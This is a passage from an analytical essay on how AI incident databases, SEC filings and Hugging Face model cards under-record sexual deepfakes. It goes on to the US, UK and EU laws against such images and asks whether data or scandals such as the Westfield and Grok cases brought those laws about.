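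The study contains little about sexual deepfakes, although they are common in the databases it uses. Deliberate misuse accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents (3,828) but only 8% of the 1,901 matched ones (about 150). A little under half of the misuse incidents that dropped out (1,706) had no named responsible company, and most of the rest involved organisations that do not file with the SEC. A private individual who uses an AI tool does not count as a responsible organisation, so a school deepfake case with an unidentified tool has no company to match. X was one of the private companies with the most incidents, so the study presumably could not match the Grok images.

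The sexual deepfakes that do stay in the sample share the MIT fraud subdomain with scams, so a company that warned investors about scammers would count as having disclosed the risk of fake nudes. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 matches and found that the passage described the right kind of harm in 89. They traced most of the errors to subdomains that combine very different harms, and the fraud subdomain could easily cause the same mistake.

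They also caution that leaving a risk undisclosed does not break the law. SEC filings exist to protect investors, and one incident may be trivial to a company the size of Alphabet. They propose making harm expensive, because a large enough fine would turn harm to outsiders into a risk that companies must disclose.

### What model documentation leaves out

Developers describe a model's limits and risks in a short document called a model card. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* examines 461,181 cards that were on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of these sections contained nothing of substance, in 52,983 cases because the developer had left the template's request for information unanswered. The other 9,668 cards, about one in 48 of all those examined, had real content, but many copied it from another card.

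The researchers used a language model to extract the risks and compared them with the risks in the MIT repository and the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Developers mostly wrote about technical limitations, safety and bias, while academic researchers wrote more about governance and effects on society. Both groups gave little space to fraud and manipulation, although malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents.

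This is probably because developers know how their model fails but find it hard to predict what strangers will do with it. That is a weak excuse for omitting sexual deepfakes, which anyone who releases an image generator can foresee. But many cards describe minor variants of language models that produce no images, so it is reasonable that they don't mention sexual imagery. The comparison also uses broad categories, so it cannot show how many developers of image generators mentioned the abuse. Still, it shows that a researcher who relied on model cards to learn which harms to expect would get a poor picture of what people have done with AI.

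### Laws against sexual deepfakes

Governments have acted much faster on this abuse than the thresholds above would suggest. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fabricated ones. In cases involving adults, the act recognises harm that is psychological, financial or reputational. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

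The UK adopted its own 48-hour rule in 2026. Creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent was already a crime there, even if the creator never shares it. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the same act would not count as an incident until it harmed somebody.

An EU ban on AI tools that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. It is one of the AI Act's prohibitions, which carry the act's heaviest penalties. Allmendinger and colleagues give the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the code of practice under the same act leaves each model developer to decide whether sexual deepfakes are a systemic risk.

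None of these laws sets a minimum number of victims or refers to sex. They therefore protect boys and girls alike, and they address a concentrated harm without anyone having to measure how concentrated it is. Fines of this size could also bring the abuse into company filings, by the route that Allmendinger and colleagues propose.

The removal rules begin with a request, so they don't help a victim who does not know that the images exist, and women may be less likely than men to find out. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US organisation that had long wanted a federal criminal law, welcomed the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act but warned that people could use the removal process to censor lawful material. The EU's ban works earlier because it applies to the tool, but regulators still have to find and fine operators who are often anonymous.

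### Whether data or scandal brought the laws about

Incident records show that sexual deepfakes provoke unusually strong demands for action. Richards and colleagues found that both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that 80% of these involved deepfakes. Among the 48 incidents that editors had tagged with a public response, the share with both unknown was 29%, about three times as high. In these cases, parents, victims and legislators responded, since there was no known company to do so. Richards and colleagues suggest that the lack of any remedy helped to mobilise people.

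The 29% is only 14 of 48 incidents, and some of those concerned celebrities' faces in advertisements, not sexual images. Editors also chose which reports to tag, and 97% of the tagged reports were not the official company statements that the tag was meant for. The details of the individual cases support the finding better than the percentages do.

The Westfield case has the most detail, with 21 tagged responses. One parent wrote to the others urging them to demand a better response from the school. The parents held meetings, the local council acknowledged the case, and British newspapers then began to cover it. A 14-year-old student started a website and a charity and went to Washington with her mother to meet lawmakers. New Jersey promised a new law, and two members of Congress, one from each party, reintroduced a bill on deepfakes of intimate images. None of these steps required anyone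 to know how many incidents a database contained.

Laws on sexual deepfakes also advanced after prominent cases. A student from the school in Aledo, Texas, that had seven victims went with her mother to Senator Ted Cruz, who became the main sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. In the UK, Parliament approved the offence of creating sexual deepfakes in 2025, but the government brought it into force only in February 2026, after the Grok scandal. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on nudification tools, but legislators added one in the months after the Grok scandal.

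In 2019, the year before the AI Incident Database opened, Virginia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, so the database could not have prompted the first laws. Other data could have contributed. Campaigners have often cited the finding that nearly all deepfake videos are pornographic and depict women, which came from counting videos rather than incidents. Such a figure can persuade a legislator that a girl's story is typical, though the story seems to have come first in every case above.

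Future statistics could easily overstate the databases' influence on laws. News coverage produces both database entries and political pressure, so the number of recorded incidents will tend to rise shortly before a law passes even if no lawmaker has looked at the databases. A better test would be to search committee reports and debates for citations of the databases, and to check whether harms with many entries but little publicity also led to laws.

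Wrongful arrests after false face recognition matches are a rough version of that test. The harm is concentrated by race, the databases have recorded it for years, and the police force responsible is always known. Yet when Richards and colleagues looked at incidents in which governments had harmed members of the public, they found only one response, which described how the Detroit police had changed their rules on face recognition after three wrongful arrests and a successful lawsuit.
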